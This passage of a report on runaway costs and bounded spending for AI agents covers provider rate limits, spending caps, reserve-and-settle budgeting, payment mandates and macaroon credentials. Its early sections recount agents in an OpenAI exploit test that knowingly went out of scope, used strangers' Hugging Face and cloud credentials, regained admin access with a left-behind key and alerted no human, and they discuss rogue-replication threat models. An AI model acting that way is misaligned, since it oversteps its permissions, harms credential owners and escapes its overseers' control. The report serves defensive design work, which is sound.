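| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
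| Helping other agents | 21 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, assigned these labels, and the investigators didn't check them closely. They had only six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. Still, the top two reasons are so common that moderate labeling errors wouldn't change the overall finding.

Most of this fits overpersistence. One of the main coordinators hoped that Hugging Face's computers were connected to the test, and seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also reports that the agents rarely gave up, and that past training had rewarded some of them for breaking out of bounds. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident, similarly said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

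But the 66 agents that wanted infrastructure or credentials in general look more like Omohundro's case. OpenAI writes that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access that might be useful to the group. One agent found credentials for a cloud computing service, noted that nobody on the board had prohibited their use, and concluded that it was free to see what the credentials gave access to.

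Some agents also volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs. Several of them had concluded that their own attempt had already failed, so they lost little by helping the others. This is consistent with Omohundro, who expected such systems to protect themselves only because survival usually helps them reach their goal.

The two explanations therefore seem to describe different stages. The agents first went beyond what they were permitted to do because their tasks were impossible and they would not give up. After that, they treated almost any access as worth having. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) takes a similar view. It classes the incident as "unauthorized resource acquisition" but says the agents appeared to be focused on the task and not on any broader goal.

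The agents often noted that the attack was out of scope and carried on anyway. One reasoned, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." A few refused to take part, but none of those the investigators examined alerted a human.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. On 13 May, during an unrelated training task, an agent looking for a missing file had used a stranger's exposed Hugging Face access token. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run could continue. In early July, OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the shared service, but a day after testing resumed, agents had found another way to the internet.

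OpenAI shut down the test after discovering the full extent of the incident on 19 and 20 July, and by 25 July it had stopped all use of the research model. It now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning during training and testing, and is training models to stop safely when a task is broken. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and cut one class of GPU allocation by 59%, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals how much researchers spend on AI coding* (2026). The outside investigation alone used about $400,000 in model credits, supplied free by OpenAI.

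### Could an agent pay for itself?

Alibaba and OpenAI were already paying for the computers, so none of these agents had to cover its own costs. An agent that escaped its operator would have to find computing power or money, and a stolen key could provide either.

The amounts needed to run agents aren't large compared with the thefts described earlier. The News International reports that in mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher's agents used more than $600 worth of model output a day at list prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. The thief who took METR's key used about $28,600 a day, enough to run the agents of nearly 48 researchers at the median rate.

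An agent would do best to use such a key directly rather than resell access or mine cryptocurrency. At the relay prices Lenhard recorded, a reseller keeps about 2% to 6% of the list price, so earning $600 a day would take between $10,000 and $27,000 of stolen usage. Earning the same amount by mining would take nearly $32,000 of stolen computing a day, based on Sysdig's 2022 estimate that miners cost their victims about $53 for every dollar they made. Mining is also slower because, according to InfoQ (2026), miners have to wait days for the money.

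The supply of keys is a weaker step than their value. Suppose an agent finds f working keys a day at random times and each lasts L days before somebody revokes it. It has f × L keys on average, and the chance of having none at a given moment is

e^(−f × L)

If an agent finds one new key a day on average and each key works for two days, the chance that it has no working key at a given moment is about 14%. If each key works for a week, the chance is about 0.1%. An agent without a working key can't call a model to look for another, so one gap could end the effort. Slow revocation therefore helps a runaway agent as well as a human thief.

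A model key also gives an agent only the use of a model that a provider runs, and the provider can cut the agent off. To be independent, an agent would need a copy of a model and GPUs to run it on. METR staff argued in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) that such agents could support themselves through scams, buy computing power and grow to the equivalent of thousands or even millions of human workers. This depends on several uncertain steps, including obtaining a capable model, competing with human criminals and continuing to rent computers without being traced.

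The UK AI Security Institute tested some of these steps in *RepliBench* (2025). The best models at the time could rent cloud servers and write programs that spread themselves, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last.

Evidence from 2026 makes some of those steps look easier. OpenAI's agents found credentials on their own, shared them and continued for days. On 19 July, agents running on a different model recovered a key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access, so the effort could outlast the agents that began it. Google's investigations have also shown that stolen model access has many buyers.

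Getting money still seems to be an obstacle for agents. IST describes a security test in which Claude Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an email account. It tried and failed to get money for one, then found a free email provider instead. No published case seems to show an agent covering its own costs for long, whether by theft or by earning money.

### What scope and isolation have to do

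A budget limits how much an agent can buy with a credential, but it does little to prevent harm that costs almost nothing. The call that deleted PocketOS's database was practically free, so even a one-dollar cap would have let it through. Only the access token's scope could have stopped it, and Railway would have had to enforce that scope for each type of action, so that permission to change a domain didn't include permission to delete a volume.

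The Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI's agents used belonged to people with no connection to the test. An operator can narrow the scope of its own credentials but not other people's, so its only protection against this kind of use is to isolate the agent by controlling what the agent's machine can connect to.

A list of permitted sites may not be enough, because an agent can still log in to a permitted site, such as GitHub, with somebody else's access token. A credential broker could prevent this by removing any credential that the agent supplies. Containment then depends on the broker and every other service the agent can reach. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access, but the shared service did.

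ROME did not need a stolen credential to mine cryptocurrency, because the GPUs were already part of its training system. Blocking outbound traffic would have stopped it from collecting money, since a miner has to send its results to a network, but the agent could still have wasted the GPUs. To prevent that, the operator also has to limit which programs can use them and for how long.

Budgets affect how often agents test these barriers. OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the message board, so smaller budgets would probably have kept some of them away. But once one agent had posted the Hugging Face credentials, every agent on the board could use them, however small its own budget.

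## Rate limits, alerts and spending caps at the providers

An operator who wants to give an agent a budget depends largely on the provider's controls. By late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all let customers set a hard cap on model spending, and AWS had started to. Customers have to set these caps themselves, and most of the caps act with a delay. The default limits are mainly rate limits and monthly ceilings that the provider chooses, some of them very high.

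### The token bucket

Many services enforce rate limits with a method called the token bucket. Here, a token is a permit to make a request, not a unit of text. The bucket holds at most B permits and gains r every second until it is full. Each request uses one permit, and the service refuses any request that arrives when the bucket is empty.

At the start of a period of length T, the bucket holds at most B permits, and refilling adds at most rT more. So the number of requests that can pass in that period is at most

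B + rT

Suppose a token bucket refills at one permit a second, and each request uses one permit. If the bucket holds 60 permits, a customer who has been idle can send 60 requests at once and another 60 over the next minute. If the capacity is one, the same customer can send only 61 in that minute. Anthropic uses a token bucket and warns that it might enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second, which amounts to a very small bucket.

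The capacity affects short bursts but has almost no effect on a bill, because the rT term keeps growing for as long as the requests continue. Over a day, the two buckets allow 86,460 and 86,401 requests.

Model providers set several rate limits at once because requests vary so much in size. Anthropic limits requests, input tokens and output tokens separately for each class of model. It estimates input tokens when a request arrives, corrects the estimate while processing the request, and counts output tokens as the model produces them.

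### The largest bill a rate limit allows

On Scale, Anthropic's highest standard tier, a customer may send Claude Fable 5.2 up to 4 million uncached input tokens a minute and receive up to 800,000 output tokens. At list prices, that comes to

4 × $8 + 0.8 × $40 = $64 a minute

or $92,160 a day. The table repeats the calculation for all three standard tiers, leaving out the bucket's capacity. The last column gives the time that spending at full speed would take to reach the tier's monthly cap.

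| Tier | Largest bill per day | Monthly cap | Time to reach the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $11,520 | $500 | 63 minutes |
| Build | $34,560 | $1,000 | 42 minutes |
| Scale | $92,160 | $200,000 | 52 hours |

On the two lower tiers, the monthly cap stops the spending within about an hour, so it can't reach the daily figure. A thief with a Scale customer's key could keep spending for more than two days.

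Cached text doesn't count toward the limit and could raise the bill much further. Scale allows 13,000 requests a minute. If each request reread 100,000 cached tokens at a cost of 2 cents, that would add $260 a minute, or about $374,000 a day.

Rate limits protect the provider's servers much better than the customer's budget. They prevent too much work from overloading a server in any one minute, but a server can sustain a manageable load minute after minute, and the customer pays for all of it. The limits also count tokens, not dollars, so the largest possible bill changes with the price. In August 2026, for example, AWS cut Bedrock's price for GPT-5.6 Sol by 20% for input and a third for output, according to FinOps Weekly's *AWS Updates 2026-08-27* (2026). That lowered the largest possible bill under the same token limit, whereas a more expensive model would have raised it.

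Anthropic says it intends its limits partly to reduce accidental overspending. It may also refuse requests when a customer's usage rises sharply, which could slow a thief who suddenly starts using a stolen key heavily. But Anthropic advises customers to avoid these refusals by increasing their traffic gradually, and a thief can do the same.

### Four providers compared

| Provider | Limit the provider assigns | Hard cap the customer can set | Stated delay |
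|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $500 to $200,000 a month, by tier | For an organisation or workspace | No figure given |
| OpenAI | Monthly amount, by tier | For an organisation or project | "Not instantaneous" |
| Google (Gemini) | $250 to $100,000 or more a month, by tier | For a project | About 10 minutes |
| AWS | Quotas for each service, not an amount of money | For a project, in limited release | Budget figures update 8 to 12 hours apart |

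None of these caps applies to a single key. An operator can approximate a per-key cap by giving each agent its own project or, at Anthropic, its own workspace, which groups keys in a similar way. The operator has to create that workspace, because Anthropic doesn't allow spending limits on the default one.

Google offers a second kind of cap through its general billing system. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes a monthly cap on one service in one project. It works for four services, including Gemini and Cloud Run, which runs customers' programs on demand. If a customer lifts the cap after it has stopped the service, perhaps to finish an urgent job, they have no cap for the rest of the month unless they also raise the amount. Moving a project to a different billing account deletes the cap.

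An operator also has to consider who can change a cap. Google says anyone with the project editor role can do so in AI Studio. An agent with this role could raise its own limit if it treated a refused request as an obstacle to its task.

A provider can also change what a cap does after a customer has set it. In May 2024, OpenAI introduced monthly caps for projects and told customers it would reject requests from any project that exceeded its cap. Willison (2024), in *15th May 2024*, concluded that it was finally safe to publish an experimental demo without the risk of "accidental bankruptcy". In a later forum thread, *Project limits not being respected*, a customer reported that OpenAI's support staff had confirmed that project limits now only sent notifications and that the documentation was wrong. OpenAI has since brought hard limits back as an option that the customer must turn on. Anyone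 who relied on the 2024 version may unknowingly have had no working cap for a while. Customers can test this by setting a very low cap on a test project and seeing whether requests start to fail.

AWS was the last of the four to offer a cap. Customers could set budgets, but these mostly sent alerts. A budget could also trigger an action, such as blocking the account from renting more servers, but only after its figures had updated. *Governing Amazon Bedrock costs*, a guide on AWS's question-and-answer site re:Post, tells customers who want a hard limit to add their own enforcement.

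In August 2026, AWS introduced a new kind of account with spending limits, according to AWS's terms, as recorded by ConductAtlas (2026). Late that month, AWS was still releasing it to a limited number of customers. When a project reaches its limit, AWS pauses the project and stops everything in it.

AWS describes the limit as "the most you'll pay per month", and its instructions for restarting a paused project mention "usage that was not charged". This suggests that AWS absorbs the cost of any overrun, whereas Google makes the customer pay. If so, AWS has a good reason to enforce the limit quickly. But the customer may lose this protection when restarting the project, because reactivation requires raising the limit to at least the month's spending plus the uncharged usage.

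On 1 December, AWS also announced spending limits for Bedrock. Administrators can set a dollar limit for each user or group, for example giving researchers more than accountants (Kelly, 2026, *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls*). *AWS re:Invent* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the service stops requests before they reach a model and includes the remaining budget in each response. An agent could use that figure to plan its work. The feature is still in preview and available only to selected customers.

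### Limits that rise and balances that refill

Providers raise their own limits as a customer's payment history grows. Google's rules are the clearest:

| Gemini tier | What the customer needs | Monthly cap |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | An active billing account | $250 |
| Tier 2 | $100 paid, and 3 days since the first payment | $2,000 |
| Tier 3 | $1,000 paid, and 30 days since the first payment | $20,000 to $100,000 or more |

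The upgrade to a higher tier is automatic and usually takes effect within ten minutes. *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (Stephen and Babar, 2026) presents this as a benefit, which it is for a growing business. However, payments for all Google Cloud products count toward the upgrade, so an old account that spends very little can reach the top tier.

This may explain why Google's cap didn't protect the Brazilian tyre shop. The shop paid about $44 a month and had been a customer for five years, so it had probably paid more than $1,000 in total and qualified for a cap of at least $20,000. The theft cost it $14,000, which is below that cap. A cap based on the shop's usual monthly spending would have been far lower.

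A theft might raise the limit that is supposed to stop it. When Google charges a customer partway through the month, as it did during the attack on the tyre shop, the payment counts toward the next tier. Google's published criteria don't distinguish payments for the owner's use from payments for a thief's.

Anthropic also moves customers up automatically, and the step from Build to Scale multiplies the monthly cap by 200. It does start some new customers on lower limits than the standard ones, to prevent fraud. At OpenAI, one newcomer who had set a $10 budget was alarmed to find a monthly usage limit of $100,000 further down the page, with no way to lower it. The newcomer asked in *How to set organization usage limits?* what a budget was, if not a limit. A cap that the customer sets doesn't rise with the tier, which is a good reason to set one even when the provider's limit is still low.

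Automatic refills also weaken a prepaid balance as a spending cap. *The token wallet that refilled itself* (Churchill, 2026) retells a *Fortune* story about Branden Jenkins, who runs the billing company Maxio. Jenkins had given an agent a prepaid wallet that charged his card another $1,000 whenever it ran out. The agent used about $1,000 worth of tokens over the weekend before he found out.

Jenkins wasn't especially bothered and considered the occasional surprise worth the gain in efficiency. The sum is small, but the setting has no built-in end, and spending at the same rate for a 30-day month would cost about $15,000. Churchill points out that only an empty wallet would have stopped the agent while nobody was watching, and the refill prevented that.

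Google recommends automatic refills to prevent interruptions, and gives the example of adding $100 whenever the balance falls below $30. It also lets customers limit the total amount refilled each month. With a starting balance of P and a refill limit of M, a customer can lose roughly P + M in a month, plus any charges incurred during billing lag. Without a refill limit, the balance does not cap the loss.

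Spending after a prepaid balance runs out can be large. In April 2026, an OpenAI customer reported in *[CRITICAL BILLING BUG] $563.88 debt accrued on a $5 Prepaid Account* that an agent running on a rented server had kept spending after the balance reached zero, leaving a debt more than 100 times the prepaid amount. This is one user's account, but it fits OpenAI's warning about late cut-offs.

### Two losses on Amazon Bedrock

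The agency that lost $14,000 in a day had keys that worked with every model on Bedrock, although its chatbot needed only Haiku. Customers used to have to enable each model before using it, but AWS removed that step in 2025, according to InfoQ. The change made access easier for legitimate customers, but it also removed a barrier that might have limited the thieves to cheap models.

The agency learned of the theft from its credit card, and a budget alert would probably have come too late. AWS updates its budget figures at most three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart. At the agency's average rate of $583 an hour, the thieves could spend between $4,700 and $7,000 between updates. The billing data behind those figures can also be a day old, so a $100 budget might not have triggered an alert until the thieves had spent the whole $14,000.

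In the other case, an agent stuck in a loop on Bedrock reportedly ran up about $30,000. AWS's Cost Anomaly Detection didn't stop it, and couldn't have by itself, because the tool only sends alerts about unusual spending. If the agent was using Claude, there may not have been an alert either. According to documentation that AWS was still publishing in June 2026, the tool didn't monitor Claude on Bedrock. AWS sells Claude through its marketplace for other companies' products, so the charges appear on the bill under Anthropic's name, and the tool ignored marketplace charges.

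A customer could easily have missed this gap, because Claude was the obvious thing to monitor on Bedrock and someone setting up an alert would have no reason to consider the bill's legal arrangements. Even Tobias Schmidt, the AWS consultant who described the agency's loss, recommended the tool as a safety net for such cases. AWS extended the tool to Claude and other third-party models on 19 August, with no setup needed (AWS, 2026).

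The tool is still slow. According to the June documentation, it could take up to 24 hours to detect unusual spending and needed ten days of data before it could judge a service new to the customer. Thieves who switch on a company's first AI service, as in several cases Google investigated, could finish long before the ten days are up.

Alerts on activity give much earlier warning than alerts on cost. InfoQ notes that AWS's activity log records a model call within minutes, while the cost takes up to a day to appear. If the agency had received an alert on the first call to any model except Haiku and revoked the keys ten minutes later, the thieves would have spent about $100 at their average rate. Such an alert requires no pricing data, but someone must be available to respond at any hour, or a program must revoke the key automatically.

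### How late figures let spending through

The overrun grows with both the billing lag and the spending rate, so the same cap can work well for one customer and badly for another. The table compares the agency's $583 an hour with the roughly $125,000 an hour in the theft that Google linked to Jet Night.

| Delay | Where it occurs | Overrun at the agency's rate | Overrun at the Jet Night rate |
|---|---|---|---|
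| 10 minutes | Google's Gemini caps | $97 | about $20,800 |
| 1 hour | A control that AWS customers can build from billing reports | $583 | $125,000 |
| 12 hours | Longest usual gap between AWS budget updates | $7,000 | the entire loss |
| 24 hours | Longest delay in AWS cost data | $14,000 | the entire loss |

Ten minutes is good enough for the agency but not for a large customer with high rate limits. Lowering that customer's rate limits also makes the cap more accurate, because it slows spending.

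Delays in billing data also make it hard to tell whether a cap or a key deletion has worked. PPC Land reports that one developer's charges grew by $200 in 20 minutes after every key had been deleted. Those charges might have come from earlier use that had only just reached the bill, or from deleted keys that still worked.

### Reserving the money before each call

An agent can exceed its spending cap even when the spending figures are up to date, because calls can run in parallel. Suppose an agent has $1 left and a thousand subagents each start a call at once that could cost 72 cents. If the system only checks whether any money is left, all thousand calls pass, and together they could cost $720. In general, N parallel calls can overshoot the cap by almost N × m, where m is the most that one call can cost.

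The solution is to reserve the maximum cost before each call and settle the actual cost afterwards, much as a hotel places a hold on a guest's card. Let C be the cap, S the spending already settled and H the total currently reserved.

1. Before the call, the system works out its maximum cost, m. For a model call, this is the input at the input price plus the longest permitted answer at the output price.
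2. If S + H + m is more than C, the system refuses the call. Otherwise it adds m to H.
3. The call runs.
4. The system subtracts m from H and adds the actual cost to S.

Since the actual cost is never more than m, S + H can never exceed C. With $1 left, only one of the thousand calls would pass.

Step 2 has to be atomic, meaning no other call can come between the check and the reservation. If two calls read the same balance before either reserves anything, both could pass.

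At Fable 5.2's prices, a call with 50,000 input tokens and a maximum answer of 8,000 tokens reserves 40 cents for the input and 32 cents for the output. If the answer is only 2,000 tokens long, the call costs 48 cents, and the other 24 cents go back into the budget.

Hadrian, a program that forwards requests to model providers, uses this method to set budgets for individual keys. By default it reserves an estimated 10 cents for each call, but a call can cost more. With $100 left in the budget, Hadrian would allow a thousand parallel calls, and if each cost 72 cents, they would exceed the budget by $620. This is still better than reserving nothing, but the cap is guaranteed only if each reservation covers the most that the call could cost.

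Reserving the worst case also ties up money that most calls won't use. If a developer allows answers of up to 64,000 tokens, the same call has to reserve $2.96. A $100 budget would then allow only 33 such calls at once, although it could pay for 208 at 48 cents each. Developers currently have little reason to choose a lower maximum, because Anthropic tells them there is "no rate limit downside" to a high one. A program that crashes during a call can also leave its reservation in place, so reservations need to expire.

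The method works well for model calls because the maximum answer length limits the price. A rented server costs money until someone shuts it down, so the system can reserve the price of one hour at a time and shut the server down if it can't reserve the next. The DN42 agent's five servers would have needed a reservation of about $11 for each hour, and every duplicate set would have needed another.

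### The case against hard caps

Providers object to hard caps mainly because they cause outages. OpenAI warns that they "can interrupt production traffic", and AWS calls reaching a limit "a disruptive experience". A cap may cut off a shop on the day its sales jump and it needs more of the service. When Google announced its mandatory caps, one customer, Donald, in *Why "[Billing Update] Gemini API usage tier updates and billing caps*, asked why Google couldn't just charge customers and let them pay.

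Spending caps can also block legitimate use. In *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED “monthly spending cap exceeded” despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026), a Gemini customer reported that Google had been refusing requests for about 15 hours, although the project had used less than half of its cap. Someone who steals a key can also use up the month's budget, leaving the owner without service until the first of the next month unless the owner raises the limit.

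These are good reasons not to force a low cap on everyone, but weaker reasons not to offer one. A hospital might accept almost any bill to keep a service running, while the tyre shop would much rather have lost its classification tool for a few days than $14,000. The customer knows which outcome it would prefer, but the provider mostly doesn't. Giving each agent its own project with a separate cap also makes an outage smaller, because a runaway agent uses up only its own budget.

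An agent's software also has to distinguish a spending cap from an ordinary rate limit. Anthropic returns the same type of error when a customer reaches its tier's cap as when it exceeds a rate limit, so a program that retries after every such error would keep failing until the next month. Both Anthropic and OpenAI include a more specific code, which the software can use to stop the job and alert a person. Recognising the cap matters more for an agent than for an ordinary program, because a persistent agent may respond to the refusal by looking for another key.

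A more serious objection is that a cap that stopped all charges would eventually have to delete the customer's stored data, because storage costs money every month. When a project reaches AWS's new limit, AWS pauses it and keeps the data, but permanently deletes the data if the customer does nothing for 90 days. With one optional setting, AWS shuts down whatever is costing the most about four days before it expects the project to reach its limit. If that is a customised model on reserved Bedrock capacity, AWS deletes the model, and the customer has to train it again.

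Stopping new model calls carries no such risk, because a refused call leaves stored data unchanged and the customer can send it again later. Google Cloud's caps block new requests, let those already running finish, and delete nothing. The customer still pays for storage and for servers already running, but those costs are usually steady, and the sudden losses described here came mostly from new requests.

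The DN42 agent's servers are an exception, because they would have kept costing money after a block on new requests. AWS has another option that fits this case better, which stops a project from creating new resources and leaves existing ones alone. This would have prevented the duplicate servers. But AWS applies it about seven days before it expects the project to reach its limit, which assumes that spending rises slowly. At the DN42 agent's average rate, it would have reached a $100 limit in 22 minutes.

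A provider can enforce a spending cap without the final bill, despite the remaining objection that metering costs in real time is difficult and expensive. Final bills depend on discounts, credits and taxes that take time to work out, and a large provider has to combine usage from many data centres. Google Cloud enforces its caps for some services with a quick estimate at list prices, and produces the exact figures later. The estimate ignores discounts, so if anything the cap stops the customer slightly early.

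Providers already count tokens in real time to enforce their rate limits. AI Radar, a digest of AWS announcements, describes a Bedrock service that sets aside the maximum length of each answer from the customer's quota and returns the unused part when the answer is complete. This is the reserve-and-settle method, applied to tokens instead of dollars. To turn it into a spending cap, AWS would have to multiply the token counts by their price and keep a running total for the month.

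Customers have built similar controls themselves. AWS re:Post's *How to enforce per-user spending limits on Amazon Bedrock* explains how to set up a control that uses Bedrock's logs, works in near real time and costs about $15.50 a month to run. A version that uses billing reports costs about $3.50 a month but takes around an hour to react. Doing this for millions of accounts would be a much larger job, and some mistakes that are tolerable in a customer's version would be unacceptable in a provider's. Still, if one customer can do it this cheaply, the expense of metering is a poor reason for a provider to leave it out.

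## Ways to give an agent a bounded right to spend

The providers' caps cover a whole account or project, so everything that spends from it shares one limit. An operator can instead build a limit into each agent's authority to spend. Payment companies have done much of the work on this because they want people to let agents shop for them, which many are still reluctant to do. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that 56% of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise a payment.

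### Payment mandates

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since given it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login and payment standards. The protocol uses mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what the user allows. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. Each starts as an open mandate, which sets limits on a purchase the agent hasn't chosen yet. The agent later adds a closed mandate for a specific purchase.

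The AP2 documentation includes an example in which an agent may buy one pair of gold sneakers from one shop for at most $200, within an hour. If the user isn't there to approve the final purchase, it works like this:

1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate naming the sneakers and the shop, and an open payment mandate with the $200 maximum.
2. A confirmation screen, which AP2 calls the trusted surface, shows both to the user. This screen must run on ordinary code with no language model involved. The user confirms, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs the mandates. They name the agent's own cryptographic key, so no other agent can use them.
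3. The user leaves. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs a statement of the items and the price, $199.
4. The agent writes closed mandates for this cart and signs them with its key. Both contain a hash of the shop's statement (a short code computed from its text), so they don't work for any other cart.
5. The agent sends the payment mandates to the credential provider, which holds the user's card details and might be a digital wallet. The credential provider checks the signatures and every limit, then issues a payment token, which stands in for the card number.
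6. The agent gives the shop the payment token and the checkout mandates. The shop checks the cart against the user's limits and starts the payment.
7. The shop's payment processor checks that the payment token belongs to this cart. The shop and the processor then issue signed receipts, which can serve as evidence in a dispute.

A payment mandate can also restrict which cards the agent uses, how often and on which dates it pays, and the total over repeated payments. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends that a mandate expire as soon as the agent could reasonably have finished the task. If a checker doesn't recognise one of the limits, it must fail closed by refusing the purchase, whereas METR's login failed open.

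AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection and that any agent could be an attacker. The companies that release the money therefore check the spending limits in ordinary code instead of trusting the agent's claim to be within them.

Version 0.2 still has gaps. To stop an agent from using one mandate for several purchases at once, AP2 relies on the agent's own software to wait for a receipt rejecting the previous purchase before signing a new one. Credential providers and card networks may reject overlapping purchases, but they don't have to. If the agent's software were faulty and nobody else checked, five simultaneous orders could each pass the $200 limit but cost $995 in total. Enforcing an overall spending limit also requires a running total of earlier payments, and the documentation doesn't specify which company keeps it.

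Ambiguous units are another risk. AP2 defines the maximum for a single payment in cents, although one of its examples is 100.50. It names no unit for the total budget, and the example is 1000.00. A developer who enters a $1,000 budget as 100,000 cents could authorise $100,000 if the checker reads the number as dollars.

Mandates suit purchases whose price is known in advance, but most cloud use isn't priced that way. The DN42 agent rented its servers on its operator's account, and AWS charged the card afterwards, so there was no checkout at which to compare the price with a mandate. An operator could still use a mandate to let an agent buy $50 of prepaid credit. With auto-reload off, the agent could then lose little more than $50, provided the service stops promptly when the balance runs out.

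### Limited credentials from payment companies

Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes a simpler credential called a shared payment token. It works for one seller, up to a maximum amount and until an expiry time, and the agent can revoke it. The seller never sees the card number. The example token in Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* expires after 24 hours and has a separate field that records how much the seller has charged so far.

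But the agent itself sets the token's maximum to match the purchase price. The token therefore protects the buyer from a dishonest seller or a thief who copies it, but not from the agent. An agent that decides to buy a $5,000 server can create a $5,000 token, unless its developer has built a separate limit into the software that creates tokens.

The business banking service Meow lets customers request a Stripe token for a single task, with an amount, a merchant and an expiry time in minutes. The customer's software requests the token with a Meow API key, and this key creates the same problem. An agent that holds it could presumably request one token after another, so the operator would have to keep the key in a credential broker or set a limit on the underlying card.

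Visa and Mastercard can check limits inside the card system. According to PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers*, cardholders can set dollar limits, restrict merchant types or ask to approve purchases as they happen, and these rules load directly into Visa's payment network. Bank of America's technical documentation for the system includes fields for an end time and a threshold amount for declining payments. Visa also checks the agent's digital signature before releasing the payment credential, and requires agent providers to register and pass certification first.

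Verifiable Intent, a framework Mastercard developed with Google, is designed to work with AP2. The credential provider vouches for the user, who authorises the agent. Mastercard has given the framework to the FIDO Alliance, which is reviewing both it and AP2.

| Credential | Who sets the limit | Main limits | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 mandate | The user | Amount, total, items, payee, dates | Version 0.2, under review at FIDO |
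| Stripe shared payment token | The agent | Amount, seller, expiry | Preview |
| Visa Intelligent Commerce | The cardholder | Amount, type of merchant, end time | Open to companies that Visa has certified |
| Mastercard Verifiable Intent | The user | Amount, items, merchant | Under review at FIDO |

Stripe says its tokens are in private preview, while the billing company Lago says the preview is public. The systems don't yet share a way to look up what a customer authorised. EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for payment cards, is developing a service that would let the companies involved in a payment register and retrieve the customer's instructions.

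### The agent that gave away $442,000

In February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde was running a cryptocurrency wallet and posting on X when a stranger asked it for 4 SOL, worth a few hundred dollars, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent instead sent about 52 million of its own tokens, recorded as worth about $442,000. The recipient reportedly sold them for about $40,000, because selling so many at once pushed the price down.

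According to its developer, the agent had crashed and restarted, and no longer knew how much its wallet held. Whatever the cause, the agent could send everything in the wallet in a single transfer that nobody could reverse, so an alert would have come too late.

If the wallet had refused any transfer worth more than $500, this mistake would have cost at most $500. A monthly limit would also have helped, but an operator often needs to set it much higher to cover a month of ordinary spending. Under a monthly limit of $10,000, one mistaken payment could still use up the full amount.

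A limit per payment isn't enough by itself. The accounting agent caught in a loop paid only about $3.33 per call, so a $500 limit per payment would have allowed all 15,000 calls. An operator needs a limit on each payment to contain a single large mistake and a limit on total spending to contain many small ones.

For crypto tokens, a spending limit also depends on how the wallet measures value. A dollar limit needs a price, which can be unreliable for a token that few people trade, and a limit on the number of tokens can become far too loose if the price rises. The wallet must also enforce the limit outside the agent's own software, because an agent that holds the wallet's private key can sign any transfer.

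Even a well-enforced limit wouldn't have made the agent better at judging strangers' stories. The agent could still have given away $500, and then another $500 to the next person who asked. A list of approved recipients would have prevented the gift, but it would also have stopped the agent from paying anyone new.

Payment mandates also leave room for an agent to buy the wrong thing. According to the AP2 documentation, an injected instruction may cause this, and the protocol guarantees only that the worst-case damage stays within the user's limits. Mastercard's framework checks the amount and the merchant automatically, but details such as brand, colour and size provide only "informational context", according to ecosyste.ms' copy of the project's description, *Verifiable Intent*. An agent could therefore buy shoes in the wrong size without breaking any enforceable limit, unless the user had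 approved specific product numbers.

PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000. This person has approved a budget but not every choice within it, which might include a non-refundable hotel. The standard the article describes records the terms the agent accepts and pauses riskier choices until a person approves them. This should catch some bad purchases, though each pause makes the agent less convenient.

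### Credentials that can only be narrowed

An agent that hands part of its job to a subagent usually needs to hand over only part of its authority. It can't do this with an ordinary API key, because the holder can't produce a weaker version of the key. Unless the operator or provider has set up a separate credential, the agent can only share the whole key or share nothing.

In the 2014 paper *Macaroons*, Arnar Birgisson and colleagues at Google and elsewhere proposed a credential that carries a list of restrictions. Anyone who holds a macaroon can add restrictions but can't remove any.

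It relies on a function called HMAC, which combines a secret with a piece of text to produce a code. Anyone who has the secret and the text can compute the code, but nobody can practically work backwards from the code to the secret. Let K be a secret that only the service knows. The service creates the macaroon with the code

s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

and each restriction cᵢ replaces the code with a new one:

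sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)

The holder gets the identifier, the list of restrictions and only the latest code. Suppose an operator wants to give an agent $50 for a research job:

1. The service issues a macaroon with the restriction "at most $50" and the code s₁.
2. The agent adds "model calls only", computes s₂ from s₁, and gives the result to a subagent without s₁.
3. The subagent adds "before 18:00", computes s₃, and passes the credential on again.
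4. When somebody uses the credential, the service starts from K, recomputes the codes through all three restrictions and compares the result with s₃. If they match, it checks that the request meets every restriction.

To remove "model calls only", the subagent would have to compute a valid code without that restriction. This requires s₁, which it never received and can't recover from s₂. Adding "at most $500" wouldn't raise the $50 limit, because the service enforces every restriction.

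The agent can narrow a macaroon without contacting the service, which is useful when it starts hundreds of subagents. But it has to keep its broader macaroon out of their reach. If a subagent runs on the same machine and can read the agent's files, it can use s₁, much as dev112's Codex session used a key meant for another program.

A basic macaroon also works for anyone who copies it. AP2 avoids this by tying an open mandate to one agent's key, but version 0.2 doesn't cover passing a mandate from one agent to another. *x402-delegation-binding* (2026), a draft technical standard from May for a system of payments between programs, ties each grant to one agent and limits how many times agents can pass the authority on. If the limit is one, the agent that receives the grant can't pass it on.

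### Dividing a budget among subagents

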